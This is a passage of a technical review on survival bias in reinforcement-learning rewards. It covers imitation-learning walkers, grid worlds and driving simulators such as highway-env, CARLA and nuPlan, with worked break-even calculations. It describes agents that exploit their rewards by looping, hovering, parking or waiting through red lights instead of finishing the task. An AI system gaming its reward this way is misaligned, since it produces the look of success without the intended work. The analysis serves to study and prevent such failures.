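In adversarial imitation learning, a discriminator estimates the probability D that an action came from the expert. The agent's reward is often −log(1 − D), which is positive for any D above zero. With natural logarithms, even an action with D = 0.1 gives a reward of about 0.1. The agent therefore receives an unintended survival bonus.

Kostrikov and colleagues isolated this effect by replacing the discriminator with one that always output D = 0.5. The agent saw no demonstrations and got the same positive reward at every step. On Hopper, a one-legged figure that must not fall over, it still scored around 1,000, about a third of the expert's score and more than an agent that directly copied the demonstrations. Hopper's own scoring includes a survival bonus, so some of that score may reflect balancing more than hopping. Still, the result shows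 that a good score on a walker is weak evidence that the agent has learned anything from the expert.

The same bias is harmful when the task has an end. In the previous section's example from *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*, looping just short of the goal yields at least as much discounted reward as finishing when the discount factor is about 0.618 or higher. At 0.99, looping yields about 50 times the reward for the final step.

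The paper tested the prediction in five small grid worlds, where the agent had to reach a square or open the right door. The agent learned from 1,000 demonstrations, each about ten steps long. With the always-positive reward, it succeeded in 3% of test episodes in the simplest world and 0% in the other four. Its training episodes always ran to the time limit, as they would if the agent were avoiding ending them.

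In *Support-weighted Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Wang, Ciliberto and colleagues (2020) found a similar problem in Lunar Lander, a game where the agent must land a spacecraft between two flags. They used ten demonstrations by a human player. In the ordinary game, an episode ends when the spacecraft crashes, flies out of view or lands. The standard imitation method averaged 258 points in this version, about the same as the human's 254.

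They then switched off every early ending, so that all episodes ran to the time limit. The spacecraft now landed from some starting positions and hovered at the goal from others. Two versions of the method had average scores of about 170 and −69, but the paper's tables are inconsistent about which version got which.

Survival bias, to which Wang and colleagues attribute the hovering, cannot fully explain it, because hovering adds no steps when every episode has the same length. Their measurements of the learned reward suggest another cause. At the landing site, the standard method rewarded switching off the engines only slightly more than firing them.

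A third version of the game more directly tests the incentive to avoid finishing. In this version, only a successful landing ended the episode, and the standard method's average fell to −7. The ordinary game fits the theory less well, because landing ended the episode there too, yet the agent still landed. One possible reason is that hovering takes skill, so waiting was risky in the ordinary game, where a crash would stop the rewards.

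### Negative rewards and learned end states

Scherer, Watson and colleagues (2026), in *Coherent Off-Policy Improvement of Large Behavior Models with Learned Rewards*, warn that positive learned rewards can lead a robot arm to "stay alive" and never complete its task. As a remedy, their method can subtract the largest possible reward from every reward, so that none is above zero and the agent gains by finishing. This suits their tasks, where an episode ends only on success or at the time limit.

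A negative reward can make failure attractive when failure also ends the episode, as the grid worlds show. In Empty and DoorKey, only reaching the goal ends an episode, while episodes in the other three can also end in failure, for instance when the agent opens the wrong door or touches lava. The table gives the share of test episodes that succeeded, from 60 episodes per entry.

| Reward | Empty | DoorKey | GoToDoor | RedBlueDoors | DistShift |
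|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always positive | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Always negative | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| Constant negative, no demonstrations | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.00 | 0.65 |
| Learned reward for the end state | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.26 | 0.70 | 0.76 |
| Positive or negative | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.97 |

With the constant negative reward, the agent solves Empty without demonstrations because it can end the episode only by reaching the goal. In GoToDoor, the same reward leads it to the nearest of four doors, which is often the wrong one.

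The bottom row uses the reward log D − log(1 − D), which is positive for moves that look like the expert's and negative for the rest. Suppose a correct move earns R and a wrong one earns −R. An agent one step from the goal earns R by finishing. If it loops instead, it earns −R + γR − γ²R + … = −R/(1 + γ), which is negative for any discount factor γ between 0 and 1, so finishing always earns more.

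That proof assumes a discriminator that always identifies the expert's moves correctly. Kostrikov and colleagues had already criticised this form of reward because it may teach a beginner to end episodes quickly. Early in training, a beginner's moves are easy to tell from an expert's, so nearly all of its rewards are negative. They tested walkers, which can end an episode by falling. The grid-world tasks took the expert only about ten steps, so the good results in the bottom row may not extend to longer tasks.

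Kostrikov and colleagues' remedy, Discriminator-Actor-Critic, has the discriminator score the end of the episode as well. It adds an artificial end state to each completed demonstration and to each episode the agent completes, and an extra input marks this state for the discriminator. If the expert always finishes and the agent loops until time runs out, the end state appears mainly in the expert's data, so it earns a high reward and the agent has a reason to finish. If the agent keeps falling and the expert never does, the end state appears mainly in the agent's data, which discourages falling.

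Kostrikov and colleagues tested this on a simulated robot arm that had to reach a block or push one block next to another. With 600 human demonstrations, the always-positive reward failed completely when the end state had no learned reward. The full method learned the tasks quickly. A shortcut that calculated the value of the end state directly, as γr/(1 − γ), was much less stable. At a discount factor of 0.99, that formula multiplies the learned reward r, and any error in it, by 99, which may explain the instability.

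All endings share the learned end state, so the agent can earn the reward for finishing by ending the episode in the wrong way. In GoToDoor, the method succeeded 26% of the time, about what random choice among four doors would give. That comparison used a version of the method rebuilt on a different learning algorithm, so the original might do better. Wang and colleagues add that the method must be given the time limit, since an episode that runs out of time should not count as finished. In the version of Lunar Lander where only landing ended the episode, the learned end state raised the standard method's average score from −7 to 110, still less than half the human's score.

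Wang and colleagues' own method multiplies the imitation reward by a measure of how closely each move resembles the demonstrations. It scored over 250 on average in the same version of the game, but during training the agent still alternated between landing and partly hovering. Wang and colleagues describe the method as only a partial solution, probably because its rewards are never negative.

### What carries over to driving

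Any agent that loses a per-step reward when an episode ends has an incentive to keep the episode going, whether it walks, flies or drives. Agents differ in how hard it is for them to stay safe without doing the task. A walker has to learn to balance and a hovering spacecraft must keep firing its engines, but a stopped car is safe with no effort. In this respect, the car resembles the figure that could stand by repeating one set of joint angles, which got stuck more easily under the same kind of bonus.

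A bonus that suits a walker may be the wrong size for a car. The walking policies in *Learning to Locomote* acted 60 times a second, so a bonus of 1 per step came to 60 points per second. With a discount factor of 0.99, rewards in about the next 100 steps get most of the weight. Those steps last under two seconds for the walker but ten seconds for a car that acts ten times a second. A walker can fall and lose its bonus well within two seconds, but a car may need much longer than ten to reach its destination.

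Driving is closer to the grid worlds with several endings than to the robot-arm tasks, because an episode can end in either arrival or a crash. An always-negative reward could therefore teach a car to crash, and a single learned reward for every ending could be the same for a crash as for an arrival. Designers who write the reward by hand can avoid the second problem by giving the two endings different rewards, as MetaDrive does. Those one-time rewards still have to outweigh any reward the car can accumulate by waiting.

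## Driving rewards that pay for survival, openly or by implication

How strongly a reward function encourages a car to wait depends on how much reward the car receives while waiting. Here, *parked share* means the reward for a step at zero speed with no damage, divided by the reward for the best ordinary step. It can be calculated from a published reward formula.

A reward term's effect is hard to judge from its name because it depends on the term's size relative to the others. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* includes a bonus for collision-free driving. If that bonus were 0.01 per step and the progress reward were 1, a parked car would earn about 1% of the reward for the best step. If the two values were swapped, it would earn about 99%.

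The earlier break-even condition can be written in terms of the parked share, s = b/(b + g), where b is the survival bonus and g is the progress reward. If crashes carry no separate penalty and a parked car is never hit, driving earns more than parking when the average number of steps between crashes exceeds ds/((1 − d)(1 − s)), where d is the discount factor. At d = 0.99, this threshold is 99s/(1 − s).

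| Parked share | Steps between crashes needed for driving to match parking |
|---|---|
| 5% | 5 |
| 25% | 33 |
| 50% | 99 |
| 75% | 297 |
| 95% | 1,881 |

Driving can never earn more than parking if the share is 100%. If it is zero, parking can be the better choice only because of a crash penalty. The share matters less if the car has no way to stop. A reward for reaching a point on the route has to be spread over the steps it takes to get there.

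### Toy cars with an open bonus

*Learning to Drive (L2D) as a Low-Cost Benchmark for Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (Viitala, Boney and colleagues, 2020) uses an explicit survival bonus. Its Donkey Car, a small radio-controlled car with a camera and an onboard computer, learns on miniature indoor tracks. In the first task, the car earns 1 point for every step on the track and loses 10 when it drives off. An episode is worth at most 1,000 points, which corresponds to three laps.

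The car in this task moves at a fixed speed and the agent only steers, so the agent cannot park, although the formula would give a parked car the maximum reward per step. Distance travelled is therefore proportional to the number of steps survived, and the survival bonus works as a progress reward.

In the third task, the agent also controls the speed, and Viitala and colleagues changed the reward. The car now earns an amount proportional to its speed, up to 1 point per step at full speed, and the penalty for leaving the track is 10 times the speed. A parked car earns nothing, whereas under the original bonus it could have earned the maximum on every step.

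A different Donkey Car reward shows how much can depend on a pair of brackets. In *On the use of Deep Autoencoders for Efficient Embedded Reinforcement Learning*, published in 2019, the car is supposed to go as fast as possible while staying on the track. *On the use of Deep Autoencoders for Efficient Embedded Reinforcement Learning* (2019) prints the reward as

1 − (|e|/e_max) × speed,

where e is the car's distance from the centre of the track and e_max is a constant. At zero speed this equals 1, the largest value it can take. A moving car earns 1 only if it is exactly on the centre line, and anywhere else it loses more the faster it goes. The parked share is 100%.

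The formula is probably a misprint, since it contradicts the stated goal. Moving the brackets makes it (1 − |e|/e_max) × speed, which gives a parked car no reward. If |e| is half of e_max and the speed is 2 units, the car earns 0 under the printed formula and 1 under the corrected one. Copying the printed formula into a new project would train the car to stop.

### Highway-env and the cost of rescaling

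An *implicit survival bonus* is a per-step reward that a stationary, undamaged car still receives, but that isn't labelled as a survival bonus. Highway-env creates one when it rescales its rewards to between 0 and 1. As calculated earlier, a car in the leftmost lane at 20 m/s or less earns 0.67 per step out of a possible 1.

In *BXRL*, Rachum, Amitai and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the simulator's four-lane motorway task to run faster and gave its full reward. After rescaling, each lane further right adds about 0.02. A slow car in the rightmost lane earns 1.1/1.5, or 0.73, and speeding up to 30 m/s or more adds only another 0.27.

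The size of this implicit bonus depends on the crash penalty. Suppose that, before rescaling, a crash gives a reward of −C and the best crash-free step gives w. Mapping the range from −C to w onto 0 to 1 means adding C to every reward and dividing by C + w. A crash-free step that originally gave a reward of 0 then gives C/(C + w). With highway-env's values of C = 1 and w = 0.5, this is 0.67. Raising the crash penalty to 10 and rescaling in the same way would increase it to 0.95.

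A larger crash penalty therefore also increases the survival bonus, and both make the agent cautious. The next table compares a car at full speed with one at 20 m/s, both in the rightmost lane. It assumes that the slow car never crashes, the discount factor is 0.99 and there is no time limit.

| Crash penalty before rescaling | Steps between crashes needed for full speed to match 20 m/s, original reward | The same, rescaled reward |
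|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27 | 275 |
| 10 | 50 | 2,525 |

With the default penalty, rescaling requires the fast driver to be ten times safer before speed is worth the risk. The gap is smaller if the return is undiscounted and covers only the default 40 steps. In that case, the break-even figures for a penalty of 1 are about 10 and 62 steps.

The Farama Foundation wants the reward to be as simple as possible and expects sensible habits to emerge from it. Its example is keeping a safe distance, which earns no direct reward but protects the car if the driver ahead brakes. A survival bonus strengthens both this caution and the incentive to creep, and the formula has no separate parameter for each.

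The permitted range of speeds determines how slow the car can get. *Conformal Policy Learning for Sensorimotor Control Under Distribution Shifts* (2023) used a similar motorway with four lanes, 50 other cars and 40-second episodes, and set the lowest speed at 20 m/s "so no policy can immediately stop". The limit mattered because one of the paper's two policies was trained on a collision penalty alone, which favours a parked car, as in the *DriveMind* comparison.

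A lowest speed of 20 m/s also makes highway-env's rescaled reward look more reasonable. In the rightmost lane, a car at 20 m/s earns 73% as much as a car at 30 m/s and covers two-thirds of the distance in the same time, so the reward is roughly proportional to distance. But the speed term stays at zero for every speed below 20 m/s. If a designer let cars slow to a standstill without changing the reward formula, a car parked in the rightmost lane would still earn the same 73%, which would create a new incentive to park.

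Rachum and colleagues describe a training run in which the agent first learned to slow down and keep to the rightmost lane. Its survival rate rose from 0.04 to 0.37 in the first million time steps. By four million steps, it kept to that lane more consistently and its survival rate had reached 0.85. It then learned to speed up and crashed more often, but the extra reward for speed outweighed the crashes.

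The break-even model predicts this order for a driver whose skill improves. The run doesn't show how much the rescaling contributed, because Rachum and colleagues describe the rescaled reward as the one they report for benchmarking and did not compare training with and without it. They also deliberately slowed the training, and this is a single run. Still, the agent did get past the slow phase.

Highway-env's parking task is an exception to the project's rule against negative rewards. The agent loses points at every step according to how far the car's position, speed and heading are from their targets, and loses more for a collision. A stationary car therefore gets the maximum reward, zero, only when it is parked correctly in its bay. If a collision ended the episode, the agent might crash early to avoid further losses, as the documentation warns.

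### Lane-keeping rewards in the Tartu study

*What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, from the University of Tartu, trained many cars together on a map of Tartu, with ten time steps per second. Two of its eight reward terms give a small amount to any car that is well placed in its lane, whether or not it is moving.

The first is for position. For a car x metres from its preferred line, the reward per step is a weight of at most 0.0025 multiplied by

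−x + 0.05e^(0.5 − x).

At x = 0 the expression is about 0.082, so the car earns up to 0.000206 per step. The second reward, for pointing along the lane, gives a perfectly aligned car 0.0025 times a weight of at most 0.025, or up to 0.0000625 per step. Together the two rewards total up to about 0.00027 per step, or 0.107 over a 40-second episode of 400 steps.

A car earns 0.25 for reaching a waypoint, a marked position along the route. A car that stands still for a whole episode earns less than half that. The waypoints are about five seconds apart at the speed limit, so a car driving at that speed earns an average of 0.005 per step from them. It also earns 0.00025 per step for moving along its lane at 2.5 m/s or more, plus the same lane-keeping rewards as the parked car. Its total is about 0.0055 per step, and the parked car earns 5% of that.

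A stationary car earns even this small reward only if it is within about 8 centimetres of the preferred line, where the position term falls to zero. Beyond that, the term is negative. At the highest weights, a car standing a metre away loses about 0.0024 per step for its position, or close to 1 point over 400 steps. One in ten cars starts the episode parked at the side of the road, where it will probably lose points by staying put.

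Most cars in training also earned less than these figures, because the study draws both weights at random for each car. At the average weights, a perfectly placed parked car earns about 0.03 over 400 steps, while the waypoint reward is always 0.25. The tests used the highest weights, but the policy had finished learning by then.

The break-even formula also shows that the implicit survival bonus hardly affects the choice between driving and parking. The penalty for hitting another vehicle at 10 m/s is up to 2 points. Suppose the discount factor is 0.99, the collision ends the episode, and a driver earns 0.00525 more per step than a parked car. Without the lane-keeping rewards, driving beats parking if the car crashes less than once in 381 steps. With them, the threshold is once in 386 steps. The choice therefore depends mostly on the collision penalty. Some cars trained with this reward got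 blocked in tests, but the lane-keeping rewards are unlikely to be the cause.

A parked car also avoids the penalty of up to 0.01 for each step on which a car accelerates, brakes or corners too hard. One such step can cancel the reward from about 37 steps of being parked. Early in training, a car that drives roughly may lose more to this penalty than it would gain by standing still. The parked car then does better because it avoids the penalty, so removing its lane-keeping rewards would not help much.

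### Rewards that give a parked car nothing

Many designs avoid an implicit bonus by tying every ordinary reward to movement. In MetaDrive, the reward for distance and the smaller reward for speed, which is calculated as a fraction of 80 km/h, are both zero when the car stands still. *Continual-RL for Generalization in Autonomous Racing on the RoboRacer Platform* (2026) divides the distance a racing car gains in each step by the most it could have gained at top speed. The car therefore earns 1 per step at top speed and 0 when parked, and it loses 1 for a collision. When a person supervises the real car, the agent also loses 1 if that person releases the safety button that keeps the car driving.

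When a reward multiplies speed by a factor that can be negative, stopping can score better than driving. *End-to-End Race Driving with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, which Knox and colleagues review, tested four rewards, all proportional to speed. One multiplies speed by the difference between the cosine of the car's angle to the lane and the car's distance from the middle of the road. If the car drifts far enough out, this factor becomes negative, so for that step moving forward loses points and standing still earns zero. The study ended the episode whenever the car stopped making progress, so an agent could not wait there indefinitely.

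A parked share of zero also doesn't show how much reward a car gets for creeping. The next table gives the reward per step at half the top or target speed, as a share of the reward for the best step. For *Extensive Exploration in Complex Traffic Scenarios using Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which studies motorway driving with a target speed of 15 m/s, the figure covers only the speed reward.

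| Reward | Parked | Half speed |
|---|---|---|
| Viitala and colleagues, third task | 0% | 50% |
| MetaDrive | 0% | 50% |
| *Continual-RL for Generalization in Autonomous Racing on the RoboRacer Platform* | 0% | 50% |
| *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, highest weights | 5% | 55% |
| *Extensive Exploration in Complex Traffic Scenarios using Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* | 0% | 7% |

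In the rows with 50%, a car at half speed earns half as much per step but takes twice as many steps to finish the same route, so its undiscounted total equals the fast car's. The agent has no reason to hurry unless later rewards are discounted or time runs out, and it has a reason to drive slowly if that is safer.

The motorway study avoids this with a speed reward that is zero up to 5 m/s, rises slowly to 0.2 at 12.5 m/s, and then climbs steeply to 1 at the target speed of 15 m/s. A car at half the target speed receives 0.067 per step, so over a fixed distance it receives about 13% of the speed reward that a car at the target speed would. Above 15 m/s the reward falls quickly, to 0.37 at 16 m/s. The study has separate rewards for lane centring and steering, and a slow car would still accumulate any positive reward from those for longer. It also counts stopping on the motorway as an accident,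 which ends the episode.

The reward in *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* has no per-step terms, only the 1 point for arriving and the 0.75-point penalties described earlier. A car has 91 steps, or about nine seconds, to arrive. A parked car earns zero, and so does a moving car until it arrives or hits something. The discount factor of 0.99 is the incentive to hurry, since at the start, arriving after 50 steps is worth about 0.61 points and arriving after 90 steps is worth about 0.40.

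Excluding cars that started within 2 metres of their goals, 99.40% of the trained cars arrived, so at most 0.6% could have idled. The policy did much worse in 13 scenes that the researchers altered to put the goals behind the cars, where an average of 41.7% of cars per scene neither arrived nor hit anything. Such goals are rare in the training data, and 15 minutes of extra training on these scenes raised the arrival rate to 100%. The reward did not change, so the failures came from lack of practice with such goals.

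Even with all reward for survival removed, an agent may still idle during training. The reward for one arrival offsets the penalties for only one and a third collisions, and an agent that steers at random early in training collides far more often than it arrives. According to the paper, the agent's estimates of future reward can then become too pessimistic, so that it accelerates less and eventually freezes on the road. The suggested remedy is to keep the agent's choices random enough, especially early on, for it to reach some goals by chance.

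The paper also describes an alternative that removes a car as soon as it collides and applies no penalty. A failed drive and a parked car then both score zero, so any chance of arriving makes driving the better choice. Early in training, though, most cars disappear within ten steps. Constantly restarting episodes slows the simulator, and the cars may rarely reach situations that come later in a drive.

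## Driving agents that waited or did not move

The share of the reward that a stationary car earns can vary along a route. In *End-to-End Urban Driving by Imitating a Reinforcement Learning Coach*, Zhang, Liniger and colleagues (2021) built Roach, an agent trained in the CARLA simulator, to teach other agents that drive from camera images. Roach's reward gives a stationary car nothing on a clear road and the maximum at a red light. In *CaRL*, Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025) trained new agents with the same reward, and some learned to wait at green lights. After a change in the training settings, others hardly drove at all.

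### The Roach reward

Roach acts ten times a second, and its reward at each step is the sum of five terms. The first is for speed:

1 − |s − s_desired|/6,

where s is the car's speed in metres per second. On a clear road the desired speed is 6 m/s, about 22 km/h. When a rule-based detector finds a hazard ahead, the desired speed falls in proportion to the remaining distance, down to zero. Hazards include vehicles, pedestrians, red lights and stop signs.

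The position term subtracts 0.5 for each metre between the car and the centre line of its route. The heading term subtracts the angle between the car and that line, in radians. The action term subtracts 0.1 whenever the steering value, which ranges from −1 to 1, changes by more than 0.01 from one step to the next.

The fifth term applies only when an episode ends. A collision, or running a red light or stop sign, gives −1 − s, where s is the car's speed in m/s, so the car loses 7 points for a failure at 6 m/s. It loses 1 point if it strays more than 3.5 metres from its lane's centre line or stays below 0.1 m/s for more than 90 seconds. When the car reaches its destination, the simulator picks a new one instead of ending the episode, so the agent has no reason to delay its arrival.

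Only the speed term can be positive. The table shows the reward for one step in four situations. The positions, angles and speeds of the two drivers are illustrative.

| Situation | Speed | Position | Heading | Steering | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parked in lane, clear road | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Stopped in lane at a red light | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Good driver: 6 m/s, 0.2 m off centre, adjusting the steering | 1 | −0.1 | 0 | −0.1 | 0.8 |
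| Beginner: 3 m/s, 1 m off centre, 0.2 radians off line, adjusting the steering | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.2 | −0.1 | −0.3 |

By the same formula, a car that stops close behind a stationary vehicle also earns up to 1 point per step. Zhang and colleagues warned that the detector could make the agent too aggressive or too cautious. On multi-lane motorways, Roach slowed down for cars in neighbouring lanes because the detector had treated them as obstacles during training. The researchers suggested using a better detector or a speed reward that doesn't depend on one.

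### Waiting at green lights

Jaeger and colleagues show an agent early in training, after about 2 million steps, standing still at a green light. Traffic lights in CARLA have long red phases and short green ones. By waiting, the agent loses some reward during the green phase but earns the full speed reward throughout the next red phase with no risk of a collision.

A flawless driver would still do better than one that waits, earning 1 point at every step by driving at 6 m/s on clear roads and stopping for red lights. Waiting becomes attractive because real drivers make mistakes, as an example with illustrative phase lengths shows.

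Suppose the light is green for 10 seconds and red for 30, or 100 and 300 steps. A waiting car earns 0 points per step on green and 1 on red. With a discount factor d of 0.99, which Jaeger and colleagues list for Roach, one red phase is worth (1 − d³⁰⁰)/(1 − d), or 95.1 points, at its start. Dividing by 1 − d⁴⁰⁰ includes all later cycles and gives 96.8. If k steps of green remain, waiting is worth 96.8 × dᵏ. The average over the green phase is about 61, which is the value of waiting for an agent that arrives at a random moment in that phase and can't tell how much green is left.

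Suppose a driver earns 0.8 points per step, as in the table, and has a chance h per step of a failure that deducts 7 points and ends the episode. Its value is (0.8 − 7h)/(1 − d(1 − h)). This is 80 with no failures, which is more than the value of waiting, but it falls below the value of waiting, to about 37, with one failure every 100 steps.

| Green phase | Red phase | Average value of waiting | Steps between failures needed for driving to match it |
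|---|---|---|---|
| 30 s | 10 s | 20 | 46 |
| 20 s | 20 s | 38 | 107 |
| 10 s | 30 s | 61 | 365 |

Longer red phases therefore make waiting the better choice for a wider range of agents. In the bottom row, an agent gains by setting off only if it can drive for more than about 36 seconds between failures.

The 90-second rule does little to change this. It ends the episode if the car stands still through several cycles, but an event 900 steps away is discounted by a factor of 0.99⁹⁰⁰, or about 0.0001. The car can also restart the count by rolling forward briefly.

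In many of the training runs, the agents later stopped waiting at green lights, which fits the example, since a more skilled driver has less reason to wait. The fully trained agents still slowed down as they approached green lights. In the drive that Jaeger and colleagues illustrate, the car travels at 4 m/s, slows to 3 m/s near the green light and speeds up to 5 m/s after passing it. They presume the agent is trying to catch the next red light.

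The reward gives some support to that reading. At 4 m/s on a clear road, the speed term is only 0.67, so this car would earn more per step by standing at a red light than by driving as it does. But the car may also slow down because the light could change too late for it to stop, and running the light at 4 m/s loses the agent 5 points and all later reward. That risk would make an agent approach carefully even if it earned nothing by waiting. Comparing approach speeds under a reward that gives nothing at red lights, with the same penalty for running them, would help separate the two explanations.

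The early waiting is a clear case of an implicit survival bonus. Unlike the bonuses in the previous section, this one is available only at certain places and times. The designers meant to reward stopping at red lights, which is correct behaviour. The problem is that the agent can choose how many red phases it sits through.

### Larger mini-batches and cars that stayed put

Jaeger and colleagues trained their agents with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used learning algorithm. PPO runs the current policy, records the steps it takes, and then adjusts the policy in small updates. Each update uses a sample of the recorded steps, called a *mini-batch*. Jaeger and colleagues raised the mini-batch size from 256 to 1,024 steps by recording four times as many steps in each round.

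They made this change under two rewards, the Roach reward and their own, which is based on how much of the route the car completes. Each result covers five training runs with different random seeds. They evaluated every trained agent three times on 36 routes, for 540 drives per result. Each route is 1 to 2 km long and contains 5 to 21 dangerous situations, such as another car running a red light. The *driving score* is the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a factor that falls with each infraction. The table gives the average score and the standard deviation across training runs.

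| Reward | Mini-batch of 256 | Mini-batch of 1,024 |
|---|---|---|
| Roach | 34 ± 7 | 2 ± 2 |
| Route completion | 21 ± 11 | 38 ± 3 |

With the smaller mini-batch, agents trained on the Roach reward completed 86% of their routes on average. With the larger one, they stayed put on many routes. By the end of training they had begun to accelerate but hadn't learned to steer, so their score of 2 reflects both idling and very poor driving.

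Jaeger and colleagues hypothesize that larger mini-batches make training more likely to get stuck in a local optimum, because updates based on more steps are less noisy and noise can help a policy escape. The experiment doesn't test this directly. A direct test could, for instance, add noise back to the larger updates.

The number of updates may also have contributed to the collapse. With the listed settings, 10 million steps of driving give about 156,000 updates at the smaller size. If the larger size used the same amount of driving, it had about 39,000, and the agents that had just begun to accelerate may have been at an earlier stage of learning. But the route-completion agents would have had the same reduction, and their score rose by 17 points. Fewer updates could explain the collapse only if something in the Roach reward made them matter more.

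The paper describes the stationary agents as getting good position and orientation rewards. Both terms are penalties, so their maximum is zero. A car parked in its lane on a clear road also gets zero from the speed term, for a total reward of zero. The beginner in the earlier table does worse by driving, getting −0.3 per step before any crash penalty.

The second finding is therefore mostly a case of a car avoiding losses by not moving, which can happen without a survival bonus. However, the same reward gives points for standing at red lights and behind other vehicles, so some of the stationary cars may also have collected a bonus. The published results don't separate the routes where this was possible from the rest.

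Zhang and colleagues originally trained Roach with a safeguard against idling. Whenever the 90-second rule ended an episode, the algorithm nudged the policy towards accelerating in situations like the last 100 steps. After a collision, it nudged the policy towards slowing down. Jaeger and colleagues based their experiments on settings without these nudges, so their results don't show whether the safeguard would have got the cars moving at the larger mini-batch size.

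### Stationary cars in CARLA's Town 2

The most extreme idling in these experiments comes from *VLM-RL* (2024), which compared many rewards on one CARLA map with 20 other vehicles. Every agent trained for 1 million steps, with three random seeds per reward. An episode ended if the car collided, strayed 3 metres from the centre line or stayed below 1 km/h for 90 seconds.

One of the rewards gave −1 for a collision and 0 otherwise. An agent trained on it with soft actor-critic (SAC), another common learning algorithm, averaged 0.01 km/h and covered 21 centimetres per episode. An agent trained with PPO covered about 3 metres. *DriveMind* tested the same reward and also found near-zero speeds.

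Several other rewards came from models that score how well an image matches a written description. RoboCLIP scored each camera image against a description of the goal. VLM-RM measured how far an image lay in the direction from "a car" to "a car is driving safely". LORD instead penalized images that resembled undesirable states such as a collision.

| Reward | Average speed (km/h) | Distance per episode (m) | Episodes with a collision |
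|---|---|---|---|
| Collision penalty only, SAC | 0.01 | 0.2 | 1% |
| Collision penalty only, PPO | 0.26 | 3 | 12% |
| LORD | 0.08 | 5 | 10% |
| VLM-RM | 0.15 | 8 | 16% |
| RoboCLIP | 0.47 | 34 | 29% |
| LORD plus a speed reward | 18.1 | 817 | 92% |

RoboCLIP and VLM-RM may have created an implicit survival bonus. A single image shows little about speed, so a car parked on a clear road can look about as safe as one driving. If the score is positive, the parked car receives it at every step. This is an inference, because *VLM-RL* doesn't report what a stationary car earned under each reward. LORD's reward is negative, and its stationary agent looks more like the one with only a collision penalty.

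In the two LORD rows, adding a speed reward raised the average speed from 0.08 to 18.1 km/h, but the share of episodes with a collision rose from about 10% to 92%. The low collision rates at the top of the table would look like good driving to anyone who didn't also check the distance.

Rewarding progress did not always keep an agent moving. In the comparison, an agent trained with the reward from a method called ASAP-RL averaged 2.9 km/h and covered only 4 metres per episode, although the reward favoured forward progress, arrival and overtaking, and penalized collisions. *VLM-RL* suggests that this reward was too conservative. The reward from another method, ChatScene, included a small constant at every step, which is an explicit survival bonus, but its SAC agent still averaged 17.4 km/h and 717 metres per episode. That reward also included a term for forward speed, and the constant was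 evidently too small to outweigh it.

### A large bonus that did not stop the car

A much larger survival bonus also did not lead to idling in nuPlan, a simulator that replays short scenes from recorded traffic. Every scene lasts 15 seconds, even if the car finishes its route sooner. Jaeger and colleagues found that agents rewarded only for route completion drove aggressively and took too little care to avoid collisions, since they had nothing left to earn after finishing. They therefore made survival worth 60% of the available reward and the original reward worth the other 40%.

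At ten steps per second, the survival bonus is 0.4 points per step. A parked car that avoids every infraction collects 60 of a possible 100 points. A car that covers half its route and crashes halfway through the scene collects 50. Ignoring discounting, if every drive ended in either that crash or a perfect run, driving would score higher on average than parking when more than one drive in five was perfect.

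The trained agents completed over 90% of their routes and scored above 99 out of 100 on nuPlan's test for cars that get stuck. The bonus had a parked share of 60%, so the share alone is a poor predictor of idling. In this simulator, each car starts at the speed of the human driver in the recording, so the agent practices driving from its first episode, even if it has not yet learned to use the accelerator.

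The starting speed also matters for another reward that Jaeger and colleagues tested, a weighted sum of scores for progress, time to collision, keeping to the speed limit and comfort, with weights in the ratio 5:5:4:2. A stationary car on a clear road gets the full score for everything except progress, or 11/16 (69%) of the total. The reward worked well on nuPlan, where the agent scored about 2.5 points more on the benchmark than the one with the 60% bonus, though it also had twice as much training.

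In preliminary CARLA experiments, the same reward made performance worse, which Jaeger and colleagues attribute to a local optimum of not driving. They say nuPlan agents escaped it because the cars were already moving at the start and because replayed traffic, which didn't react to the agent's car, could hit it if it was stationary. The second reason seems weaker, because their nuPlan rules didn't end the episode when another vehicle hit a stationary car.

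The CARLA result is the closest match in driving to the humanoids that stood still for their survival bonus. The evidence for it is weaker, though, because it comes from a remark about preliminary experiments that gives no idling rate.

### Overcautious plans after fine-tuning

Some newer driving systems start from a large model trained to imitate human drivers and use reinforcement learning only to refine it. In *Sometimes You Gotta Run Before You Can Walk*, Ye, Sun and colleagues (2026) studied how the order of the rewards affects such systems. Their method samples several planned paths for the same scene, scores each one, and makes those that score above the group's average more likely.

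The researchers started with a model that already made too little progress and refined it for three epochs with one of two rewards. The first favoured progress and quickly made the car faster, but collisions and departures from the road increased, and the overall score fell below its starting point. The second gave up to 1 point each for avoiding at-fault collisions, staying on the drivable area and ending near the human driver's endpoint. An unsafe plan got zero. Under this reward, the model stayed cautious and improved slowly.

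Using the progress reward first and the safety reward second worked better than using either alone. AutoDrive-P³, an existing planner, was originally trained with strict safety rules that were gradually relaxed. On NAVSIM, a benchmark built from real driving scenes, the new order raised its progress score from 83.7 to 88.9 (human drivers score 87.5) and its overall score from 90.2 to 91.8, with 5 epochs of training instead of 10. Safety scores fell slightly, and the time-to-collision score dropped from 96.6 to 95.5.

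A second planner, ReCogDrive, had started from training that favoured progress. The new order lowered its progress score from 86.5 to 85.9 but raised its overall score from 90.6 to 91.0. The effect on progress therefore seems to depend on how cautious the planner was beforehand.

These cars were slow but did not stop, and a survival bonus is an unlikely explanation. Under the safety reward, every plan that hits nothing and stays on the road gets 2 of the 3 points, including a stationary one. The method subtracts the group's average, so those points give a stationary plan no advantage over other safe plans. Each plan also gets a single score, so a slow car can't earn more by making the episode last longer. The successful second stage used this same safety reward, so the order of training mattered more than the reward for safe but slow plans.

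### Cars that got stuck without earning anything

In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, the trained cars got blocked in 17% of CARLA test scenarios. Some pulled out to pass a vehicle and met another coming the other way. Both cars braked, and then neither moved to clear the road. Others stopped partway through a tight turn they had room to complete. The researchers suspect such turns were unfamiliar, because the cars had not trained on CARLA's maps.

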